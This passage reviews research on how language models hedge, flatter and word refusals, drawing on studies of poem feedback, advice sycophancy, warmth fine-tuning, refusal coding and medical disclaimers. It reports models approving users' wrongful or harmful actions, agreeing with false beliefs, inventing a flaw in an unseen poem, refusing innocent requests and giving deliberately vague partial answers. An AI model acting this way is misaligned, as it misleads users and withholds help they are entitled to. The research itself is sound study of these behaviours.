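Two studies that counted hedges found more of them in what people wrote or said than in model output. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers. People used hedges from a list by Ken Hyland roughly 40% more often than the models did. However, persuasion rewards sounding sure, and a model that hedges little in this task may still hedge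 more when commenting on a user's poem.

Running a meeting gives a speaker more reason to be tactful. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, used recordings in which four people play a team designing a remote control. For each of 199 remarks by the project manager, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small tuned model, the preceding conversation and had it write its own remark.

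| | Project managers | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per remark | 23.5 | 38.5 |
| Hedges | 116 | 94 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | about 25 | about 12 |
| Empathy words | 3 | 30 |
| Empathy words per 1,000 words | about 0.6 | about 4 |

Llama hedged about half as often as people but used about six times as many empathy words. Khan and colleagues combined the two into one score, which was higher for people because hedges were much more common than empathy words. That score would make people seem softer if it were taken as a measure of softness. The separate counts fit the idea, raised by the tests of reward models, that post-training could reduce expressions of doubt while adding sympathy, but they are based on only thirty words.

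The difference in the combined score is also fairly weak. It missed the researchers' threshold for significance when they compared only the 73 pairs of similar length. Their method of choosing human remarks may have favoured hedges, since they looked for questions, phrases such as "how might" and, in longer remarks, modal verbs. The people were also speaking, while Llama was writing, and speech contains plenty of "sort of" and "maybe" even when nobody is trying to save face.

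### Whether tuned models hedge more

Tuned models do not consistently hedge more across genres. People hedged more in quizzes and meetings, and GPT-3.5 modulated its confidence less in statistics reports. The clearest evidence that tuning can increase hedging is the picture-description experiment, in which preference training had that effect. The formal style is much more consistent, with long words, nominalizations and participial clauses appearing across many genres. When models edit essays, they also replace first-person language with impersonal statements.

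An impersonal style can also soften a text in ways that lists of hedges miss. Brown and Levinson count avoiding "I" and "you", and turning verbs into nouns, among the strategies of negative politeness. For example, "There is room for improvement in the introduction" is gentler than "you wrote a bad introduction". Writers can also limit a claim with an "if" clause or attribute it to unnamed critics. But the formal style appears in stories and news reports too, where no listener needs protecting, so it is probably more a general habit than a response to threats to face. Experiments on feedback are a better test of politeness because researchers can vary how bad the news is.

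Lists of hedge words also count words that aren't being used as hedges. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) compared a trained classifier with human coders and found that many of their disagreements concerned "just" and "like". "It was like a cave" makes a comparison, while "it was, like, a cave" may hedge. The study suggests that tone of voice might settle such cases, but that can't help with written answers. Large language models without special training could not recognise hedges reliably either, so using one to count them would not have solved the problem at the time.

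Most of these studies can't identify the cause of the style, because they compare people with finished assistants. A tuned model that hedges less than people do may still hedge more than its base model because of post-training. Comparisons with base models avoid this problem but measure the combined effect of all post-training. The stylistic benchmark gives slight evidence that the method of harmlessness training matters little for overall style. Anthropic's Claude models, which learned from written principles, were scattered among OpenAI's and Google's rather than forming their own group. However, all three companies train their models to avoid harm, so the Claude models could also be scattered this way if harmlessness training affected style similarly at each company.

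Comparing training checkpoints gives a somewhat better idea of when the formality arises. *Answering in the User's Variety* measured how far replies change when a user writes informally, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as the requests differ. For the 7B version of OLMo 2, the figure fell from 0.413 in the base model to 0.009 after DPO. The preference stage lowered it in all ten model families tested. Replies still adapted to formal requests, scoring 0.141 in the same model after DPO. Preference training therefore seems to make models less likely to reply casually. But the researchers did not vary the safety examples separately, so their contribution to the formality is unknown.

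## Experiments on feedback and personal advice

Yoon and colleagues' experiment controlled how good a performance was and what the speaker wanted to achieve. The same task can show whether a language model softens only bad news or everything. Personal advice is a less controlled test, but it is closer to what people use assistants for, and it includes cases where the user is in the wrong.

### Judging a friend's poem

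Zhao and Hawkins gave eleven models the task, with the same scale of 0 to 3 hearts and the same eight remarks to choose from. They added a version with no stated goal to see what models do by default.

Four of the models came in both a base and a tuned version. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of choices rank the remarks identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

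| Model | Match with people, all goals: base → tuned | Match with people, told to inform: base → tuned | Match between default and "be kind" answers: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.19 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.54 |

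If post-training made models kinder, the default answers of the tuned versions should look more like their "be kind" answers. That happened only with the smallest model, which often failed to do the task at all. Model size affected how well the models matched people much more than tuning did.

Zhao and Hawkins noticed that models sometimes kept softening their remarks about a poor performance even when the goal was to inform, and they suggested that training to be "helpful and harmless" might be the cause. Results from the base models give this little support, since three of the four matched people less well than their tuned versions did when told to inform. The paper's other correlation measure gives a less clear result, with Mixtral matching people less well after tuning and Qwen matching them better. A poor match can also have causes other than softening.

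In the second part of the study, 156 people and three tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own remarks. Another 156 people compared the remarks and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest, at about 72%, when the goal was to inform.

One example may help explain why. In this scenario, a speaker who wanted to be both kind and informative was giving feedback on a poem worth 0 hearts. A person wrote "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." The model's reply contained praise for the effort, followed by the criticism that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". The scenario included no poem, so the model invented this fault, though it makes the reply sound more informative. Evaluators who reward specific feedback in such a test may be rewarding made-up content.

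Zhao and Hawkins also used two language models to label the politeness strategies in each remark, then corrected the labels by hand. As performances got better, people used fewer strategies of negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness. The models being studied kept using them in praise. One person called a poem worth 2 hearts "pretty good", while a model praised most of it but wrote that it could be improved.

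Hedging good news doesn't fit well with the idea that models hedge to protect the user's face, because good news contains no criticism to soften. Brown and Levinson regarded compliments as impositions, which might be a reason to hedge them, but people in the same scenarios hedged their compliments less than the models did. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training may have put avoiding harm ahead of natural conversation. This is a conjecture, because they tested no base models in this part of the study, and every model they did test had received harmlessness training alongside other training.

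The preferred and rejected remarks did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies, so hedging doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' preferences, either.

### Inferring a model's goals from its remarks

Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights in Yoon and colleagues' formula from the remarks that models chose. A large weight on kindness means that a model's choices resemble those of a speaker who wants the listener to feel good, whatever caused the model to make them. As before, φ is the balance between informing and being kind that the speaker tries to project.

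They first tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By default, these models projected informativeness much more than kindness, and letting them reason before answering raised φ by about 0.2. When the prompt told the models to make somebody feel good, φ fell sharply, the weight on self-presentation rose, and the weight on information fell. Murthy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, because such a speaker tries to look kind without giving much weight to the listener's feelings or to the truth. People given the same goals changed their choices far less than the models did.

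The researchers then followed two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, through preference training. They trained each model on either Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data or UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises following instructions and telling the truth. The Anthropic data led to a higher weight on kindness, and UltraFeedback to a higher weight on information. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

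This is what the harmlessness explanation predicts, but the experiment has several weaknesses as a test of it:

- Anthropic's dataset also contains helpfulness comparisons, and the researchers did not train on the two parts separately.
- Both models had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows only what further training adds.
- In the runs that used reinforcement learning, the same public reward model scored the answers for both datasets. Any difference there must come from the prompts or from an earlier round of fine-tuning on each dataset's preferred answers.
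- The 8B version of Llama 3.1 is the model that often failed at the multiple-choice task in Zhao and Hawkins' study, so its fitted weights may not mean much.

The starting model also mattered more than the dataset. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever dataset the researchers used.

### How models and people give advice

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used real requests for advice rather than invented scenarios. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, and their test, ELEPHANT, measures five forms of it. It measures four of them in answers to 3,027 open-ended questions about matters such as relationships and exhaustion, each with a human answer from Reddit or an advice columnist. For the fifth, it uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether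 they were at fault. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators at least 83% of the time.

| Behaviour | What counts | People | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassurance and sympathy without criticism | 22% | 76% |
| Indirect language | Hedging, or suggestions instead of instructions | 20% | 87% |
| Indirect action | Only coping or reflection, nothing that changes the situation | 17% | 53% |
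| Accepting the framing | No challenge to the user's assumptions | 60% | 90% |
| Moral endorsement | Clearing a user whom Reddit judged to be at fault | – | 42% |

The largest gap between models and people is in indirect language, which models used more. The phrase "might help" alone appeared in 18% of the models' answers and 37% of GPT-4o's. In quizzes and meetings, people hedged more than models did. The results may differ partly because ELEPHANT records only whether an answer is indirect, so a long answer has more chances to be counted than a short one. ELEPHANT also counts suggestions, such as "You may want to look at your lease", which express no doubt about any fact.

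The human figures are probably lower than they would be for people in general. Strangers on Reddit lose nothing by being blunt, and the forum's readers may upvote punchy replies. A friend who has to see the user again would presumably be gentler. Cheng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not represent advice within close relationships.

Indirect action is the best evidence in ELEPHANT that advice loses content. In one example, a user suspects that everything their boyfriend says is a lie. A person replied "End it", which gives both a verdict and a next step. GPT-4o recommended open communication and professional help, which leave the relationship as it is. However, both replies were based on only one side of the story, so some caution about ending the relationship is reasonable.

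The models' wording was easier to change than their advice. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to avoid each behaviour, all the scores fell. But the model then challenged users' assumptions superficially, without raising the kind of useful objections that people did. Removing "might help" from every answer could therefore make the prose blunter without adding substance to the advice.

The figure for moral endorsement can also mislead on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by blaming everybody. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared 18% of the users whom Reddit had blamed, but it blamed 47% of those whom Reddit had cleared. For GPT-4o, the figures were 52% and 5%. Gemini looks less sycophantic on this measure partly because it blamed users more often in both groups.

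### Approval of what users did

A larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models approve of what users have done or plan to do. On average, the 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to the 2025 preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the tests took place between March and August 2025, so they cover models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 but none released after August.

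On posts from the same Reddit forum, the models approved of the user's behaviour in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster. The researchers found the same pattern with other baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers.

The models also approved of 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, including a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Harmlessness training is a poor explanation for this result, because a model that had learned to oppose harm should object to forgery, and one that had learned to avoid blame should at least avoid approving of it.

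These percentages leave out answers that took no clear side. For the open-ended questions, the typical model explicitly judged the user's action in only 885 of 3,027 answers, or about 29%. The researchers left implicit approval and neutral answers out of their main results because human annotators could not reliably tell them apart. The study is therefore much better evidence that models flatter than that they are vague. The remaining 71% of answers would be more useful for testing whether models are noncommittal, but they include both evasive answers and ones that simply gave practical help.

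### Acknowledging a view without deferring to it

A defender of today's assistants could object that much of this is good manners. Suppose the tenant had burned a hole in the carpet and still wanted his whole deposit back. An assistant might say, "I can see why losing that money makes you angry, but a burn is damage, so he can charge you for it." Or it might say, "You're right to be angry, and he's being unfair." Both replies acknowledge his anger, but only the second defers to his view of the dispute.

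The objection has some force against ELEPHANT. ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation is meant to exclude sympathy that comes with criticism, but its measure of indirect language could count a gentle correction the same as a failure to correct. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, accept that some of the measures may penalise appropriate empathy or politeness.

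In one experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of a reply's verdict and its style separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. The verdict strongly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The style had no significant effect on either.

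In one further experiment, researchers told people either that a person had written the reply or that an AI system had. The stated source made no significant difference to these effects. In another, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
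|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of the people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

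We can't tell how much of the difference came from the model's approval and how much from its disapproval. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of the live model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants were presumably in the right in their conflicts, and a model that condemned them regardless could have led them to make apologies they didn't owe.

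The researchers had no neutral condition for comparison, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This is a serious problem for assistants that withhold judgment to stay out of a quarrel, because the user may think they agreed. In the politeness model, Bob can infer bad news from faint praise because he knows what Ann could have said. Users hoping for support apparently do the opposite and infer approval when a model doesn't criticize them.

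People also preferred the replies that misled them. They rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to want to use the model again. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward approval, intentionally or not.

### Training a model to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests the role of warmth directly by training models for it and aiming to change nothing else. The researchers took real conversations between people and language models and had each model answer rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation, that was meant to preserve the content. They then fine-tuned five already tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on the warmer answers, without any aim of reducing harm.

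The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

On average, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average, though some combinations of model and question were much worse than others.

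The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Brown and Levinson's formula would predict something like this, since correcting somebody who is already unhappy threatens face more, and a deferential user has less power over the model. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's false belief.

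In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Other answers are less plainly false. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say that it can't. A warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". This compliments the idea when the reader needs to be told that it doesn't work. A count of hedges would miss the problem because the opening contains no word such as "perhaps".

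Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations:

- **General damage from training.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safety training.** The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models wrote 734 characters on average and the originals 877, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points.
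- **Fine-tuning of any kind.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above.

The warm and cold training answers may have differed in more than warmth, but these are unusually good controls. They show that training for a pleasant manner is enough to make a model give up true statements, even with no harmlessness data added. They don't rule out that harmlessness training has the same effect, because all five models had already been through post-training, which in most or all cases would have included safety data.

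The similar refusal rates suggest that warmth and the avoidance of harmful requests can change separately. The earlier tests of helpful-only models also suggest this, because those models were colder but no more willing to contradict anyone.

### Where the softness in advice comes from

Cheng, Yu and colleagues checked whether ordinary preference data reward softening, using 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS). None of the datasets was built to label harmlessness. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in accepting the user's framing or suggesting indirect action.

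This supports the idea that preference training makes models stop expressing doubt about facts and speak more softly to people. But in these datasets the softness comes from general preferences, so harmlessness labels are not needed to explain it. The thin advice is harder to explain this way, because the preferred answers were no more likely than the rejected ones to avoid direct action.

Some of the softness may not come from training. Klem and Peters gave four newer models 1,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster. They sent each post to each model through the interface for programmers and through the public website. On their websites, companies often give the model extra instructions, and may add memory features or further safety checks.

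All four models softened their criticism more on the website. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of indirect answers was 31 percentage points higher on the website. The odds of an indirect answer were also higher on the website for ChatGPT-5.3, by a factor of about four, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by a factor of about 1.3. If the company runs the same model in both places, its training can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is instructions to be warm and supportive, which fits the large effect of prompts in the study by Murthy and colleagues. However, Klem and Peters could not see the instructions or test them separately.

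The websites did not make every kind of sycophancy worse. Klem and Peters also described the same conflict from each side in turn and asked who was at fault. A model that tells both people they were not at fault contradicts itself whoever was right, so this test avoids the problem with harsh models. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82% of cases through its API but in only 43% on its website, while ChatGPT did so more often on its website, by 24 percentage points. A researcher who tests only one version of a product could therefore misjudge what its users see.

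The pursuit of users' approval explains models' sympathetic and approving answers better than harmlessness training does. People rate approving answers more highly, and softened answers are more common among the preferred answers in ordinary preference data. Warmth is a closely related cause, and the only one here that researchers have isolated with good controls. Harmlessness training may add some kindness, as the results with Anthropic's data suggest, but it can't easily explain why a model would approve of a forged signature.

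Hedged praise fits this explanation badly. A people-pleasing model would call a good poem good, and so would a warm one. Hedged compliments fit better with a habit of avoiding commitment, which harmlessness training could encourage if it penalises answers that might turn out to be wrong. The hedging could also be part of the formal style that tuned models use everywhere. Giving Zhao and Hawkins' free-writing task to a helpful-only model and a harmlessness-trained version of the same model would be a good way to test whether harmlessness training is responsible.

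## How deployed models word their refusals

Harmlessness training acts most directly on refusals, so any softening it teaches should be easy to find there. Politeness theory also predicts softening, because a refusal threatens the user's positive face by rejecting something they asked for, and their negative face by getting in the way of their plans.

### How people say no

CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, divides refusals into the refusal itself and the remarks before and after it. In its example, a boss asks an employee to stay late. The employee refuses directly with "but I can't", and softens it by saying "I'd really like to" beforehand and apologising and mentioning plans afterwards.

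Americans who decline an invitation also tend to express regret and give an excuse, according to CARLA, while those who reject a suggestion often propose an alternative. People can hedge the refusal itself, as in "I don't think I can make it". Sadler and Eröz note that people often negotiate a refusal over several turns, and that how direct they are usually depends on the speakers' status.

These are all refusals of ordinary requests. An employee whose boss asked for help hiding a theft might well refuse without apologizing, so the way people turn down everyday requests is an imperfect standard for how a model should refuse harmful ones.

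### Coding the parts of a refusal

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of softening in language models. They chose 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, 132 from a safety benchmark and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, defamation and self-harm. They sent every prompt to 16 models, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, and labelled the 3,200 results in three layers.

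An invented example shows how the labels work. Suppose the landlord asks for a letter threatening to hurt the tenant if he claims his deposit, and an assistant replies:

> I can't help with that. Threatening someone is wrong and probably illegal. It would be better to send him an itemised list of deductions, and I can help you write one.

| Layer | What it records | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|
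| Action | Whether the model did what the user asked | Non-compliance |
| Rationale | The main reason for refusing: ethics, company policy, inability or none | Ethics |
| Wording: directness | Whether the refusal is explicit or the user has to infer it | Explicit |
| Wording: other features | Apologies, hedges, sympathy, criticism, alternatives and so on | Negative stance ("wrong and probably illegal"), normative suggestion ("It would be better"), alternative offer ("I can help you write one") |

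The "probably" would most likely not count as a hedge. The scheme covers words that weaken the refusal itself, such as "I may not be able to do it", rather than doubt expressed elsewhere in the reply.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently, and GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

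The two annotators agreed perfectly on action and rationale, and their average kappa for wording was 0.95. That is unusually high, probably in part because they had refined the scheme together over three rounds of practice. GPT-5.5 matched their final labels well on apologies (kappa 0.93) and fairly well on negative stance (0.79). It was less reliable at judging whether a reply supplied an alternative (0.61). It agreed with the human label on that question 83% of the time, but chance would have produced about 57% agreement.

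### Firm refusals

The models did all or part of what the user asked in 21% of cases, and a safety filter blocked another 2% before the model could reply. Li and colleagues analysed the wording of the 2,461 refusals that made up the remaining 77%.

About 90% of these refusals were explicit, and GPT-5.5 found no hedges in any of them. The human coders had found none in the 77 refusals they labelled, so GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have missed many. The models gave ethics as the main reason in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited company policy in 6% and claimed inability in 1%. They offered help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied an alternative in 39%. For example, a model might refuse to break into somebody's account but explain how users can secure their own.

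These averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | No reason given | Apology | Negative stance | Alternative offered | Alternative supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
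| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

The brief refusals of GPT-4o and the Llama models are consistent with training that teaches a model to avoid blame, though GPT-4o added an apology. Most of the newer models openly criticise the request and refuse without hedging, as we would expect from training that teaches moral disapproval.

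When current models refuse a harmful request, they usually say so plainly, and most give a reason. This contradicts the complaint that harmlessness training makes models hedge and say less, in the cases where that training should matter most. Zappavigna (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a discourse analysis which found that chatbots moralise in their refusals even when they open with an apology, so counting apologies would be a poor way to tell whether a refusal is gentle.

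### Where the apologies came from

Models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. This is one of the study's most reliable results, because a second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first, GPT-5.5, about every apology in the replies that both labelled as refusals. The overall pattern of wording barely changed when the researchers repeated the study with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts.

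The decline is not universal. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, still apologised in 61% of its refusals, although the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in only 14%. Llama 3.1, from 2024, never apologised. Its usual refusal was "I can't fulfill that request" or something similar, while GPT-4o's was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". GPT-4o used this exact sentence in 72% of its refusals that gave no reason. Such an apology is probably more a stock phrase than a judgment about how the user will feel.

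OpenAI has described a training method that could produce this formula. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote rules for an ideal refusal, one of which called for a short apology and another of which ruled out judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that an answer had each feature, and training added these estimates to the ordinary reward:

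total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the probability that a feature is present and w is its weight. If an apology had a weight of 1 and judgmental language a weight of −2, an answer with a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and a 0.5 probability of being judgmental would gain 0.9 for the first and lose 1 for the second. The researchers fitted the real weights so that ideal refusals would score above badly worded refusals, and both would score above harmful answers.

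According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used such rewards since it launched GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o therefore probably apologised because its harmlessness training rewarded apologies. If so, harmlessness training can directly cause social softening, and a developer can presumably remove the softening by changing the rule. OpenAI has not said whether it changed the rule for GPT-5.3.

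Human labels can also introduce unplanned stock phrases. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere. A model trained with human safety labels also refused about 15% of innocent requests in a human evaluation, compared with 3% for a model trained with the rules and 2% for a helpful-only model.

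Reinforcement learning on helpfulness data alone also made the model safer, although the data contained no requests for unsafe content. This makes the cause harder to identify. Mu and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness in general. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from personal advice, where ordinary preference data already favoured gentle wording.

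### Whose face a refusal protects

Li and colleagues argue that current models protect their own face at the user's expense. Saying "I'm not able to do that" places responsibility for the refusal on the model, while citing company rules places it on the company. Saying "that would be wrong" blames the user and presents the model as a moral authority. The models almost never apologise, which fits this reading because apologising makes the speaker lose face.

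The argument depends largely on what counts as criticism. The coding scheme treats calling a request illegal or harmful as a negative stance, just like calling it inhumane. But an assistant can hardly explain why it won't write a threatening letter without saying that threats are illegal or harmful. Anthropic also trained models to explain their objections. Some of what Li and colleagues describe as moral authority may simply result from giving reasons.

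They also report that the models often make "normative suggestions", which present another course of action as better than the user's. This label is much less reliable than the one for apologies. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 examples that people had identified, and labelled the rest as ordinary alternatives. "You could send an itemised list instead" and "it would be better to send an itemised list" give the landlord the same advice, so the measured amount of preaching depends partly on who or what judges the wording.

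The concern is most serious for requests about suicide and self-harm. Models expressed more sympathy and regret when refusing these requests than for any other group of harms, and criticised the request less often, but about 40% of these refusals still took a negative stance. Li and colleagues point out that people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed, and that British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

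The worry is reasonable, but the label covers very different kinds of remarks. One example in the judge's instructions is a refusal that calls self-harm "a destructive behavior" before discussing its dangers. A distressed reader might find this cold or take it as concern. The study didn't measure user reactions, so it doesn't show which is more common.

Sympathy can also be unwelcome. When one user asked how to paralyse somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues see this recommendation as another way of judging the user, since it treats the request as a sign of illness. A person who was having such thoughts might welcome the suggestion.

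These results don't show that models refuse less politely than people do, because Li and colleagues compared the models with research on everyday human refusals and did not ask people to answer the same 200 prompts. They also included no base models or helpful-only versions, so their figures don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training.

### What users prefer

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment comparing users' reactions to several styles of refusal. According to later researchers, people found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

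Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight replies each. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply. Before participants read a reply, the researchers told them to imagine either an innocent or a malicious reason for the request. A person asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a humour book or looking for material to offend people.

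| Kind of reply | What it does | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Gives everything the user asked for | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details and never says it is refusing | Best of the four alternatives to full compliance |
| Refusal with a reason | Refuses and explains why | In between, and slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Refuses and offers related information | In between |
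| Direct refusal | Refuses without a reason | Worst |

Compared with full compliance, direct refusal lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction more than twice as much as partial compliance did. The motive participants imagined having made very little difference by itself. But participants were only pretending to have malicious aims, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took the role.

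They define partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which is close to the evasive prose users complain about. People apparently prefer it to an open refusal, at least when they read a single reply and have no chance to act on it. Someone who later discovered the important part was missing might feel differently. Safe-completion training also rewards partial help, but a model can give that help and still be open about what it left out.

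If developers followed users' ratings, they might therefore train models to be vague. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested would mostly discourage this. They often gave partial compliance the lowest score of the four alternatives, and several ranked direct refusal highest when the user's motive was malicious. The nine language models in the study also used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. This is a clear change from Anthropic's early harmlessness labels, which rewarded evasion.

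Explaining a refusal helps, but perhaps only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 replies, some of which said the system was unable to answer. Giving a reason made people more satisfied when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information rather than harm, so people might react differently to moral objections.

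None of these experiments isolated the effect of an apology, so they don't show whether users miss the "sorry" that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have mostly dropped. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give reasons to doubt that a chatbot can apologise in the moral sense. If they are right, the "sorry" was a polite phrase that never expressed remorse.

A model can refuse some requests bluntly and still hedge when it answers others. For example, it could flatly refuse to write the landlord's threatening letter but fill its advice about the deposit with caveats. The closest category to such advice in Li and colleagues' study covered specialised subjects such as law and medicine. It contained only ten prompts, and models refused them 47% of the time, the lowest rate in any category. The researchers did not label the wording of the answers models gave when they complied, where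 a phrase like "I'm not a lawyer" would matter most.

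## Disclaimers and neutrality on medical, legal, political and moral questions

A model has no good reason to refuse a question about a rash or a rent deposit, but it can still add "I'm not a doctor", refer the user to a professional or avoid taking a side. Researchers have looked for all three behaviors in answers to sensitive but legitimate questions. Their results differ greatly, partly because they count different things.

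### The fall in medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The questions came from common web searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The images were mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, each paired with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The researchers gave each model every question and image three times in early 2025, so the years in their results refer to the models, not the tests.

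The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", because it doesn't describe the model's limits.

| Year of model | Models tested on the questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
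| 2024 | Nine models from five companies | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The fall is large, but these averages make it look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and without it that year's average would be a little over 1%. Most of the other models had therefore nearly stopped giving disclaimers by 2024, a year earlier than it appears from the table.

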